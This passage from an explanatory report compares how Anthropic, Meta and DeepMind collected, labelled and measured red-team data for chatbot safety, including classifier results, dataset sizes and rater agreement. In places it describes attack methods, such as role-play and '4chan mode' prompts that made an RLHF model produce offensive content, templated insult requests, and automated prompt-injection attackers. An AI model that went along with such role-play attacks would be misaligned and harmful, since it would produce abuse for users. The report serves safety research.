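For BAD, Meta had three other people check each label in a separate task. Xu and colleagues included examples in their test set only when several of these checkers agreed. They acknowledged that this could miss remarks that offend a minority. Most checkers may see nothing wrong with a remark that insults a small group, and requiring agreement then discards the opinion of the person best placed to judge it.

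The researchers used the labels to train a classifier with 622 million parameters. It had only two outputs, safe and offensive, so it did not use the guesses about how many people would object. The training data included the workers' messages as well as the bots' replies, because the classifier would have to check both sides of a conversation.

To catch remarks that are offensive only in context, Xu and colleagues also gave the classifier earlier messages. Of the lengths they tried, training on each message together with the three before it gave the best overall results. Tested with the same amount of context, that classifier reached an F1 score of 80.6. A classifier trained on single messages scored 76.6 on single messages but only 66.5 when it also received the three earlier ones, so extra context helped only if the classifier had been trained with it.

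When the classifier flags a message from the user or the chatbot, the user receives a safe reply instead. Xu and colleagues tried a fixed apology and a change of subject to one chosen at random from a list of 1,087. In the example, the classifier might flag the advice about chilli powder, and the user would receive an invitation to talk about paddleboarding. The invitation becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can respond sensibly to the user's next message.

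A filter like this depends heavily on the quality of its classifier. If the classifier flags too many harmless messages, the chatbot will keep changing the subject for no obvious reason. In ordinary conversations, the classifier trained on BAD triggered a change of subject in 0.3% of the chatbot's replies, compared with 4.9% for the one from 2019.

Xu and colleagues also tried to build safe behaviour into the chatbot itself. They ran classifiers, though not the one trained on BAD, over its training conversations. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot could then learn to change the subject without a separate filter, so nobody could make it unsafe simply by removing one.

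### What each kind of label can express

| Label | What it covers | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparison | Two replies to the same message | Which reply is more harmful | Whether either reply is acceptable, and what is wrong with it |
| Meta's safety label | One reply | Whether the reply is safe, and roughly how many people would object | Which of two safe replies is better, and what kind of harm an unsafe one does |
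| DeepMind's verdict | A whole conversation | Whether the chatbot broke one named rule | Any harm that the rule does not cover, and which reply broke the rule |

A comparison can rank two bad replies without showing that both are bad. Suppose one reply suggests the chilli powder and the other suggests hiding the flatmate's keys. If the worker picks the chilli powder as more harmful, the training data treats hiding the keys as the better reply. If the worker finds the two equally bad and expresses only the weakest preference, Anthropic discards the comparison, leaving no record that both replies were harmful.

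This problem shrinks when a preference model learns from thousands of pairs. Advice to hide someone's keys may beat the chilli powder reply in one comparison but lose to a polite refusal in another, so its score should still be fairly low. Bai and colleagues found evidence of this by using their preference model to score the chatbots' opening replies in the BAD conversations. The replies that Meta's workers had labelled harmful received significantly lower scores, although the model had learned from comparisons and probably from quite different conversations.

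However, comparisons do not provide a cut-off below which a reply is unacceptable. Anthropic's rejection sampling always showed the best of its 16 replies, even if all of them were bad. Meta's filter could reject a reply altogether because people had labelled individual replies as unsafe.

Another solution is to let people write a better reply. Late in the project, Anthropic allowed its Upwork workers to edit one of the assistant's replies, and recorded the edited version as better than the original. The edits affected less than 10% of the data from that period. Because the data from that period contained no attacks, the edits did not affect the harmlessness comparisons.

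Safety labels have the opposite weakness, because they do not rank safe replies. The chatbot could explain why tampering with food is a bad idea and suggest a labelled shelf, refuse without a reason, or change the subject to paddleboarding. All three are safe, so the developer cannot use a safety classifier to favour the useful explanation.

Labels for individual replies or conversations can identify examples good enough to imitate. Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained Sparrow directly on its own replies from attacks in which it broke no rule and raters judged the conversation at least "good". DeepMind also trained it on the winners of preference comparisons, although a winner may only be the better of two poor replies.

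The main advantage of DeepMind's verdicts is that they identify the problem, whereas a comparison or a safety label shows only that something was wrong. But each verdict covers only one rule. DeepMind reduced this limitation by having some conversations rated for several rules, which took more human work.

All three laboratories also collected more detailed judgements than they used. Anthropic ignored the strength of the preferences that it kept, Meta's classifier had only two categories, and DeepMind removed the "unsure" verdicts. The loss in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also accepts a probability as a label, so a mild preference could count as 0.7 instead of 1. The loss would then be lowest at a score gap of 0.85, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap widens. DeepMind did something similar with ties in some of its preference data, giving each reply an equal probability.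 For mild preferences, however, developers would have to decide what probability a click represents, and two workers who click the same button may not feel equally sure.

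## Checking how large and how varied the data were

The laboratories recorded different kinds of labels, so they counted different things when reporting the size of their data. A preference model needs many examples to learn from, and the examples need to be varied because thousands of attacks of one kind teach a model little about other kinds of harm.

### Totals in different units

| Laboratory | What one item is | Number of items |
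|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A harmlessness comparison: one choice between two replies | 44,000 (42,000 from the first assistant, 2,000 from versions with rejection sampling) |
| Anthropic | An attack: one whole conversation | 38,961 (17,739 of them against one model) |
| DeepMind | An adversarial dialogue: one conversation aimed at breaking a rule | 14,576 |
| DeepMind | A preference comparison: one choice among two to five replies | About 49,900 |
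| Meta | A BAD dialogue: one conversation of about 14 messages | 5,784 |
| Meta | An utterance: one message from either side | 78,874 |

These totals count different units, so they do not show who had the most data. Meta's number is the largest in the table because it includes every message from both sides, but Meta held the fewest conversations. Its bots wrote 38,904 of the messages, almost exactly the number of Anthropic's attacks, but each attack is a whole conversation. Ganguli and colleagues describe their dataset as an order of magnitude larger than Meta's BAD dataset. It has nearly seven times as many conversations, but they were shorter. If they averaged three exchanges, they would contain about 117,000 model replies, three times as many as Meta's bots wrote.

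Anthropic's two totals overlap because workers made the comparisons during their attacks. Bai and colleagues typically got about four comparisons from each conversation, so 42,000 comparisons represent roughly 10,500 conversations.

The 38,961 attacks also cover Anthropic's 12 models unevenly. The company collected 17,739 of them against the largest version of its first assistant because it needed them to train the preference model. Each of the other 11 models received between 1,151 and 3,081. Only 7,871 attacks, about a fifth, targeted models trained with RLHF.

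DeepMind's preference comparisons look similar in number to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, but DeepMind's raters chose the best reply overall rather than the less harmful one. One choice could also produce several training pairs. When a rater picked one reply out of four, Glaese and colleagues paired it with each of the other three. The 49,900 comparisons would give about 121,000 pairs. DeepMind also reused 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite, its earlier system for answering questions with quoted evidence.

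The datasets are closer in size when only failures are counted. Anthropic's workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, or roughly 13,600. Meta's workers labelled about 9,200 bot replies offensive, and DeepMind's raters found a broken rule in about 7,100 ratings. The units and standards differ, but no laboratory had more than about 14,000 recorded failures to learn from.

More data also brought diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their preference models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons raised accuracy about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

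Better labels could make up for a smaller dataset. Glaese and colleagues set aside 30% of 538 adversarial dialogues for testing and trained two classifiers on the rest. One classifier received the wording of each rule, while the other was trained only on whether a dialogue had broken any rule. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random rule-breaking dialogue as riskier than a random rule-following one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier given the rules scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, the classifier given the rules still scored 0.81, higher than the general classifier trained on all of it.

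### How many people the attacks came from

Counting how many attacks each worker wrote is a simple first test of variety. At Anthropic, about 50 of some 300 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

With shares like these, the probability that two randomly chosen attacks came from the same person is at least 1.3%, the same as in a group of 77 people who all contribute equally. By this measure, Anthropic's 324 recruits provided no more variety than that group would have. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) puts the exercise among those with 100 to 999 red-teamers, which is correct as a headcount but does not reflect this concentration.

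A small group can still produce varied attacks. Anthropic's workers typically chose a different topic for each of the five attacks in a task. Bai and colleagues suggest that experienced workers may have moved to more unusual conversations because Anthropic discouraged repetition.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific or skilful workers had distorted the comparison between language models. They fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline, and their main results held. This makes the comparison more trustworthy, but it does not show how varied the attacks were.

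### Repeated templates

Some workers saved time by using a template. Ganguli and colleagues give the example "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". A worker who tried 20 groups of people and all 26 letters could write 520 attacks without needing a new idea. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, so an MTurk worker would earn between $780 and $990 for these attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues warn that many of the template-based attacks are redundant, but do not say how many. One way to estimate the number is to count the short word sequences each attack shares with the others. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a common version of this test, Self-BLEU. Attacks that differ only in the name of a group and a letter would overlap almost completely.

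A worker can defeat this test by rewording the same request, so researchers also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. Similar texts get similar lists, and greater distances between embeddings suggest greater variety. However, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* cautions that widely spread embeddings do not guarantee different styles of attack or kinds of risk.

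Repetition is also a problem in safety tests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 items in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to others. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so its score can exaggerate how much it has learned. The safety datasets in that study contained far more duplicates than a set of mathematics problems did.

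### What the attacks were about

Anthropic's reviewers labelled 1,000 attacks by topic, half against the largest prompted model and half against the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each transcript, and each could choose up to two of 20 tags. Ganguli and colleagues drew up the tags from published lists of harms, the rules that content moderators use, and the 100 most harmful conversations in their data.

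The five most common tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. Three of the top five categories concern insulting or unfair treatment of people, which fits the instructions to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The frequencies therefore reflect what workers thought to try, and do not show which harms would be most common or serious in real use.

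"Other" was also a common tag, although Ganguli and colleagues give no figure for it in their text. They conclude that a fixed list is unlikely to cover every kind of harm. Their conclusion is persuasive because they had already looked through the worst conversations in their data when writing the list. But the tag does not distinguish attacks that contained new kinds of harm from those that were merely hard to classify.

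The sample is large enough to show the main topics but not to rule out rare ones. If one attack in 1,000 concerned a particular subject, a random sample of 1,000 attacks would contain no example of it about 37% of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues made a map of the whole dataset. They took an embedding of every transcript from their largest prompted model and used the program UMAP to reduce each one to a point in two dimensions. Transcripts with similar meanings should land near each other. The researchers then read the transcripts in groups of neighbouring points and named each group by hand.

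The map showed some small groups that would be easy to overlook in a sample. One contained subtle attempts to get misinformation, another concerned animal abuse, and a third held 916 attempts to get people's personal information. The map is less useful for measuring variety, because flattening the embeddings distorts distances and a wide area need not contain more varied attacks than a narrow one. The embeddings also cover the assistant's replies, so two transcripts may be close together partly because the assistant answered in the same way.

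Ganguli and colleagues thought that their attacks were more varied than those in BAD, but did not measure the difference. Meta's analysis of BAD gives this view some support. Xu and colleagues sorted the workers' offensive messages into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensiveness, whereas Anthropic's tags also cover topics such as lying and organised crime. However, the conversations themselves may differ less than the categories do.

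A fair test would also have to compare equal numbers of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, notes that larger sets score higher on the number of categories covered and on a common measure of variety. One could draw 5,784 of Anthropic's attacks at random, repeat this many times, and compare the average result with BAD's.

### Why DeepMind had so little data on some harms

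DeepMind assigned the rules, so it could control the balance of topics, but some of Sparrow's 23 rules still received far more ratings than others. The last column below shows the number of ratings for each rule multiplied by the share in which raters found a violation.

| What the rules cover | Rules | Ratings | Share of ratings | Violations found (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human | 4 | 11,904 | 43% | 4,070 |
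| False claims and professional advice | 7 | 7,564 | 27% | 1,500 |
| Clear and relevant answers | 4 | 3,589 | 13% | 880 |
| Stereotypes, hate and harassment | 7 | 3,510 | 13% | 450 |
| Harm in general | 1 | 955 | 3% | 210 |

The four rules about posing as human prohibited Sparrow from claiming feelings or opinions, a human life history, a body, or a relationship with the user. The rule about feelings and opinions received 4,302 ratings, more than the seven rules about stereotypes, hate and harassment combined. The rule about sexual aggression received 284, the fewest of any rule. Raters found a violation in only 13% of those, so the rule model had about 37 examples of the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

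This imbalance was largely deliberate. DeepMind had set limits on harmful subjects to protect its workers, so it collected the least data on some of the most unpleasant behaviour. It also started work on the more harmful rules later in the project.

Glaese and colleagues suspect that this shortage helps explain why training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attacks on its rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. This is plausible for the first three rules, which each had about 550 ratings or slightly fewer. It is less plausible for the other two, which each had more than 1,000 ratings, more than the rule about staying on topic. Glaese and colleagues also suggest that Sparrow often found web pages that appeared to support its medical answers, which seems a more likely explanation for the medical advice rule.

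### What the attackers missed

DeepMind's general rule against harm provided a rough check on whether its specific rules missed anything. In at least 19 of 566 dialogues aimed at the general rule, workers found harms that none of the specific rules covered. All of these harms involved misinformation or information that could be dangerous to reveal. Those dialogues were only about 3% of the total, but the instructions listed the specific rules as examples, which may have steered workers towards harms DeepMind already knew about.

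Anthropic's staff found a larger gap in the dataset by attacking their own models. They asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character or enter "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts, and it did. This attack exploits the model's helpfulness, because playing a part is normally a reasonable request. Ganguli and colleagues say their dataset lacks some of the successful kinds of attack that staff discovered, such as role-play. Collecting more attacks from the same workers might not have filled the gap.

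The dataset also lacks requests for malicious code and does not cover copyright or trademarks, which experts had considered when they tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

Even a topic that appears in the data may have poor labels. Workers without technical knowledge may have labelled a useless recipe for a bomb or drug as more harmful than a vague answer containing one correct and dangerous detail, and a list of the topics in Anthropic's data would not show such errors.

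All three laboratories worked in English. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to attack six chat models in five-exchange conversations, translating the messages automatically. On average, 41% of the English conversations produced an unsafe reply, compared with 45% in Spanish, 59% in Arabic, 66% in Hindi and 71% in Japanese. Translation errors may have affected some of these results, and two of the languages lacked official support in some models, but tests in English alone would still have missed most of the difference.

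The attacks came from a narrow range of people, which may also have left gaps. Deng (2025) notes in *PersonaTeaming* that red-teamers' identities and backgrounds can shape their strategies and therefore the risks they find.

### The decision to publish

Anthropic released its red-team transcripts in August 2022 as part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset that also includes its helpfulness comparisons. Each transcript comes with the worker's rating, an anonymous worker number and a harmlessness score from the preference model. Anthropic kept the preference model private.

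One of the main arguments for publishing the data was that many outside researchers could not have afforded to collect it, since the crowdworkers alone had cost $60,000 or more. Ganguli and colleagues hoped that others would use the data to build safety classifiers and study automated attacks. They also wanted to encourage laboratories to share their findings, and noted that the BAD dataset had already been useful to other researchers.

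However, someone could use the released data to train a deliberately harmful model. Ganguli and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, which an independent researcher trained on 4chan posts and released in June 2022. The transcripts could also upset readers, expose weaknesses in existing products, or give Anthropic bad publicity if people picked out the worst examples.

GPT-4chan illustrates the danger, but it also shows that people could already make an offensive model from material on the open web. Publishing the attacks probably added little to that risk. It gave researchers thousands of attempts to get past a model's safety training, with labels showing which had worked, and such data were harder to find elsewhere.

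Before publishing the data, Anthropic used a program to search the transcripts for personal information such as postal addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers, and removed every transcript that matched. Some of the details were invented, including one address that the researchers checked and found did not exist. They removed these transcripts anyway because other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to verify. The program may have missed some real details. The removed transcripts probably included some of the most successful attempts to obtain personal information, so the public dataset is probably weaker on that subject.

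Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured publication. Ganguli's team still felt it had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. Outside researchers later used the data. An independent team audited HH-RLHF, and Singhania and colleagues included a public test set with 300 prompts from Anthropic's attacks.

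### Human and machine-written attacks compared

Language models can now write attacks much faster than people and make it easy to cover a list of topics evenly. Singhania and colleagues asked people to write opening messages for seven kinds of harm and received 117, including 47 about misinformation and only 6 about privacy. They then had one language model write 100 for each kind. The spread was even because of this quota, so it does not show that the model was more inventive than the people. Each batch also started from five human-written examples.

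Covering more topics does not necessarily add variety within each one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. One used language models to cover more topics, and also used human writers because he considered their attacks more nuanced and sophisticated.

*emb-diversity* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from essays. It measured the average distance between embeddings within two sets of essays on the same topics, about 800 by people and a similar number by language models. The two sets were almost equally varied in meaning (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models), but the human essays were far more varied in style (0.348 compared with 0.089). If the same pattern holds for attacks, a machine-written dataset could cover the same topics as a human one and still leave a classifier unprepared for the many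 ways in which people phrase things.

Training a model to attack successfully can reduce variety further. Across the three training runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour fell by 35% to 40%, though the attacks still succeeded. The training rewarded the model for repeating what worked, just as payment by the task rewards crowdworkers for doing so. The study did not measure how many human strategies the attacks covered.

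*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. *RedTopic* (2025) found that greater success went with less variety. Both findings can be true because *RedTopic* measured the range of topics, while the later study measured variety among attacks with the same goal.

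In at least one test, attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded substantially more often than attacks written by people. The attacks were meant to plant hidden instructions in material an AI system reads, and for *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers replaced a set of human-written ones with GPT-Red's. The researchers also describe GPT-Red's attacks as highly diverse, but they based this on reading them and did not measure their variety against that of the human attacks.

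## Measuring how far raters agreed about harm

A large and varied set of attacks is of limited use if people disagree about which replies were harmful. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of toxic-comment classifiers which found that inconsistent labels caused many errors. Developers can check for this problem by having several people label the same items and comparing the results. Anthropic and DeepMind both did so in 2022 and found considerable disagreement. Later research has clarified some of the causes.

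### Raw and corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two people give an item the same label. It is easy to understand but can mislead, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures allow for this:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative result means less.

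Suppose two people compare pairs of replies and agree on 63% of them. If each person picks the left-hand and right-hand replies equally often, guessing would produce 50% agreement. Their agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26.

The same 63% can give a rough idea of how accurate each person is. This requires assuming that every pair has a right answer, that both people are equally likely to find it, and that their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

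p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

The solution is that p is about 0.75, so each person is right about three quarters of the time. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate. If one of them is always right, the other is right only 63% of the time.

Raters agree by chance more often when one label is much more common than the other. For *Just Say No* (2021), five crowdworkers labelled each of 2,000 discussion threads that included chatbot replies. Pairs of workers agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a message was offensive and 85.1% of the time on its stance towards earlier messages. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement on offensiveness and 81% on stance.

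Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are two common measures that correct for chance agreement and work for more than two raters. Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. It treats every difference as equally serious, so on a scale from 0 to 4, the difference between 3 and 4 counts as much as the difference between 0 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings and count small differences as less serious than large ones. For yes-or-no labels, the two measures give almost the same result.

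Researchers disagree on what counts as a good kappa score. Ganguli and colleagues describe kappas of up to 0.55 as "poor to fair", while *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) calls a kappa of 0.37 moderate.

### Anthropic's results

The 63% in the example is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. The sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so this rate does not measure agreement about harm alone. Because the sample was small, the true rate could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

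Bai and colleagues considered this agreement poor compared with similar projects. They suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained to predict the workers' choices. One explanation is that a model trained on thousands of labels averages out some individual mistakes.

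Low agreement also makes a preference model hard to test. If workers' labels are right 75% of the time, a model that always identified the better reply would match only 75% of them.

Anthropic separately measured agreement about how successful attacks were. The three reviewers who tagged each of the 1,000 sampled transcripts by topic also rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues compared the reviewers' ratings with each other and with the attacker's own.

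| Who gave the ratings | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure (0 to 2) | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 shows that many disagreements were about degree, such as whether a successful attack deserved a 3 or a 4. If about 35% of the ratings counted as successes, as in the attackers' reports for the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%.

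Reviewers also agreed with each other more than with the attackers. This may be because an attacker knows the aim of the attack and judges the replies against it, while a reviewer sees only the transcript. Ganguli and colleagues did not test this explanation. The difference matters because Anthropic used the attackers' ratings as one measure of each model's safety.

### DeepMind's test of specific rules

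Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, while DeepMind wrote rules. Glaese and colleagues tested in an experiment whether specific rules worked better than a general one.

Sparrow's developers collected 1,078 dialogues with the prompted model they built it from. In 538 of them, workers tried to make the model break one specific rule about harm. In the other 540, workers targeted a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful", with the specific rules listed as examples. The developers randomly gave the model either its usual prompt or a less safe one that made harmful responses easier to provoke.

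Other raters then judged every dialogue against every rule, including the general one, with two people independently rating each combination. To prevent fatigue, nobody judged more than five rules for the same dialogue. DeepMind did not normally collect so many ratings, but it needed them here to compare the two kinds of rule on the same dialogues.

Workers who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than workers who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially clear for the rule against financial advice. Few people seem to think of financial advice as a harm, even when they see it on a list.

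Glaese and colleagues combined the ratings for specific harm rules into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, because of the five-rule limit, a combined verdict probably drew on several people's judgements, so the clearer wording of the specific rules may not explain the whole gain.

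The rules also helped with classification. The two classifiers described earlier both learned from the 538 rule-specific dialogues, but the one given the wording of each rule reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other. With half the training data the gap was wider, as the classifier without the wording fell to 0.69. Both classifiers learned from the same ratings, so the advantage came from knowing which rule each rating concerned. This result does not show that better agreement between raters produces a better classifier.

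Specific rules made labels more consistent but left gaps. In at least 19 of the dialogues aimed at the general rule, workers found harms that the specific rules didn't cover. A developer who relied only on the specific rules would have had no record of these failures. Keeping a general rule as well reduces the risk of missing such harms.

Raters could still disagree when a rule was worded specifically. They agreed poorly about microaggressions, which DeepMind defined as statements that subtly communicate bias against historically marginalised groups. Two people can accept this definition and still disagree about whether a remark is subtly biased. Violations were also rare, at about 10% of the ratings in DeepMind's full dataset, which makes it harder to get a high agreement score after correcting for chance. If two raters agree 90% of the time about a rule broken in 10% of dialogues, their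 corrected agreement is only 0.44. If the rule were broken in half of dialogues, it would be 0.80. Glaese and colleagues suggested that better instructions, more training for raters, or structured debate might help.

DeepMind's raters also disagreed about which of three replies was best. They agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties, and alpha was 0.44. The 67% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 63%, because guessing among three equally popular replies would produce only 33% agreement. DeepMind was also comparing raters who had passed the same tests, while Anthropic was comparing its researchers with workers who had received no definition of harm.

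### Why raters disagreed

An agreement score cannot show why people disagreed. The DICES dataset is better for studying this because it has far more ratings per item than any of the 2022 datasets. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to each rate the same 350 conversations from Google's attacks on LaMDA. The raters answered 16 questions about different kinds of harm, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for these ratings.

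Careless work accounts for some of the disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters, about 15%, for poor work: some had finished suspiciously quickly, and others had given every conversation the same label. Paid workers may hurry to earn more, and public users sometimes give false labels on purpose.

Careful people also make mistakes. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion in which several of them tried to decide whether Sparrow had replied acceptably to a user who asked for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman, but withdrew the objection after a colleague pointed out that it had not. A third then noticed a different flaw both had missed. Crowdworkers who label conversations alone have no colleagues to correct them.

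Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues looked for these disagreements by training a small, readable model to predict each DICES rater's labels. Each model consisted of simple rules, such as one that marks a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared the rules in each rater's model with those in a model trained on expert labels.

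Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better instructions or a practice test could correct this.

Other raters disagreed with the experts about cases the instructions did not settle, so neither group was clearly wrong. These raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject after a harmful remark without objecting to it, while the experts considered this safe. Meta's chatbots had changed the subject in this way as a safety measure. Some raters also objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

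Clearer guidelines can reduce this kind of disagreement. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* reports that rewriting the guidelines gradually raised agreement, but the final kappas still ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 across three kinds of harm.

Missing expertise is another cause of disagreement. Crowdworkers, for example, had to judge instructions for making drugs or bombs. In DICES, safety specialists at Google also labelled each conversation. One specialist proposed a label and a group of five checked it. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. Of all conversations, 30% were unsafe only according to the specialists and 4% only according to the crowd.

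The specialists also wrote Google's rating guidelines, so they may have caught these harms when the crowd did not because they applied a stricter standard as well as because they knew more. Experts also sometimes disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, which the study attributes to different professional frameworks and norms. Hiring experts can prevent factual mistakes, but a developer may still have to choose between schools of thought.

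### Rater background and values

People may also disagree because they hold different values. In one DICES conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that millennial raters considered this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, raters with a college education objected when the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, but raters with a high school education or less did not. These are single examples, and the researchers warn against using a person's background to predict their judgement.

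Raters' backgrounds explain rather little of the variation in harm ratings across a whole dataset. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. The participants rated requests rather than a chatbot's replies, so the percentages might differ for the 2022 data.

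The raters in *PluriHarms* disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harmfulness, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A researcher or someone at risk might need this information. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so their data contain more disagreement than ordinary requests would produce.

Culture has a similarly modest average effect. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Knowing a rater's zone reduced unexplained variation between raters by about 5% on average, as did knowing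 age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. In six of the eight datasets, culture improved predictions even after the researchers accounted for demographics.

Raters can disagree sharply about particular items even when the average effect is small. For example, one comment in these datasets expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with more secular values considered it harmful, but all five from countries with more traditional values did.

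Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their values and counted the items that most people in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of items met this test in most of the datasets. The estimate is rough because a group could have as few as three raters, in which case one vote could change the result. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

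In a second, larger part of DICES, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and 130 were probably unsafe to a majority in only one of the two countries. For 107 of these, or 11% of all the conversations, that country was India. A developer with only American raters would probably have labelled these 107 safe. For their 2022 campaigns, Anthropic and Meta recruited only in the United States, and DeepMind only in the United Kingdom, so none of them could have detected such differences.

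Recruiting a wider range of people will not by itself produce agreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, spread almost evenly over 30 demographic groups, and found an inter-rater reliability of only 0.24. A developer could raise its agreement score by hiring people with similar backgrounds, but this would make the labels more consistent without making them more widely acceptable.

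### Averaging and minority views

The usual response to disagreement is to combine many people's labels. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of five about 90%. Bai and colleagues relied on a version of this argument, although they did not usually collect several votes on the same pair of replies. Instead, they used the preference model to combine judgements of similar pairs. Glaese and colleagues note that earlier projects had trained better models and obtained meaningful overall results despite low agreement.

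Averaging does not correct mistakes that many raters share, such as the preference of Anthropic's workers for replies with broken web links. In DICES, the majority label from about a hundred raters differed from the specialists' label in 34% of conversations. If the specialists were right and each rater had made only occasional random mistakes, the two labels would almost always have matched. Many raters must therefore have shared a different standard or the same misunderstanding.

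Averaging also treats a minority's objection like a mistake. Suppose a remark demeans a group that makes up 10% of the raters, and only members of that group recognise the insult. A majority vote will label the remark safe, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't change the result. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority had labelled safe. The largest groups' views tended to be closer to the majority's, partly because those groups supplied more of its votes.

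A preference model preserves some information about raters' disagreement, because the gap between its scores for two replies can reflect how the votes divided. But reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, so the trained assistant may give the majority's choice far more often than the vote would suggest, and the minority's votes may hardly change what it writes.

An alternative is to treat an item as harmful if anyone objects. DeepMind did this when it trained the classifiers in its experiment, counting a dialogue as a violation if either of the two raters found one. This protects minority views but also keeps every careless objection. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless dialogues by mistake, at least one of two raters will flag about 10% of them, and at least one of 20 will flag 64%. A model trained on such labels could learn to refuse many acceptable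 requests.

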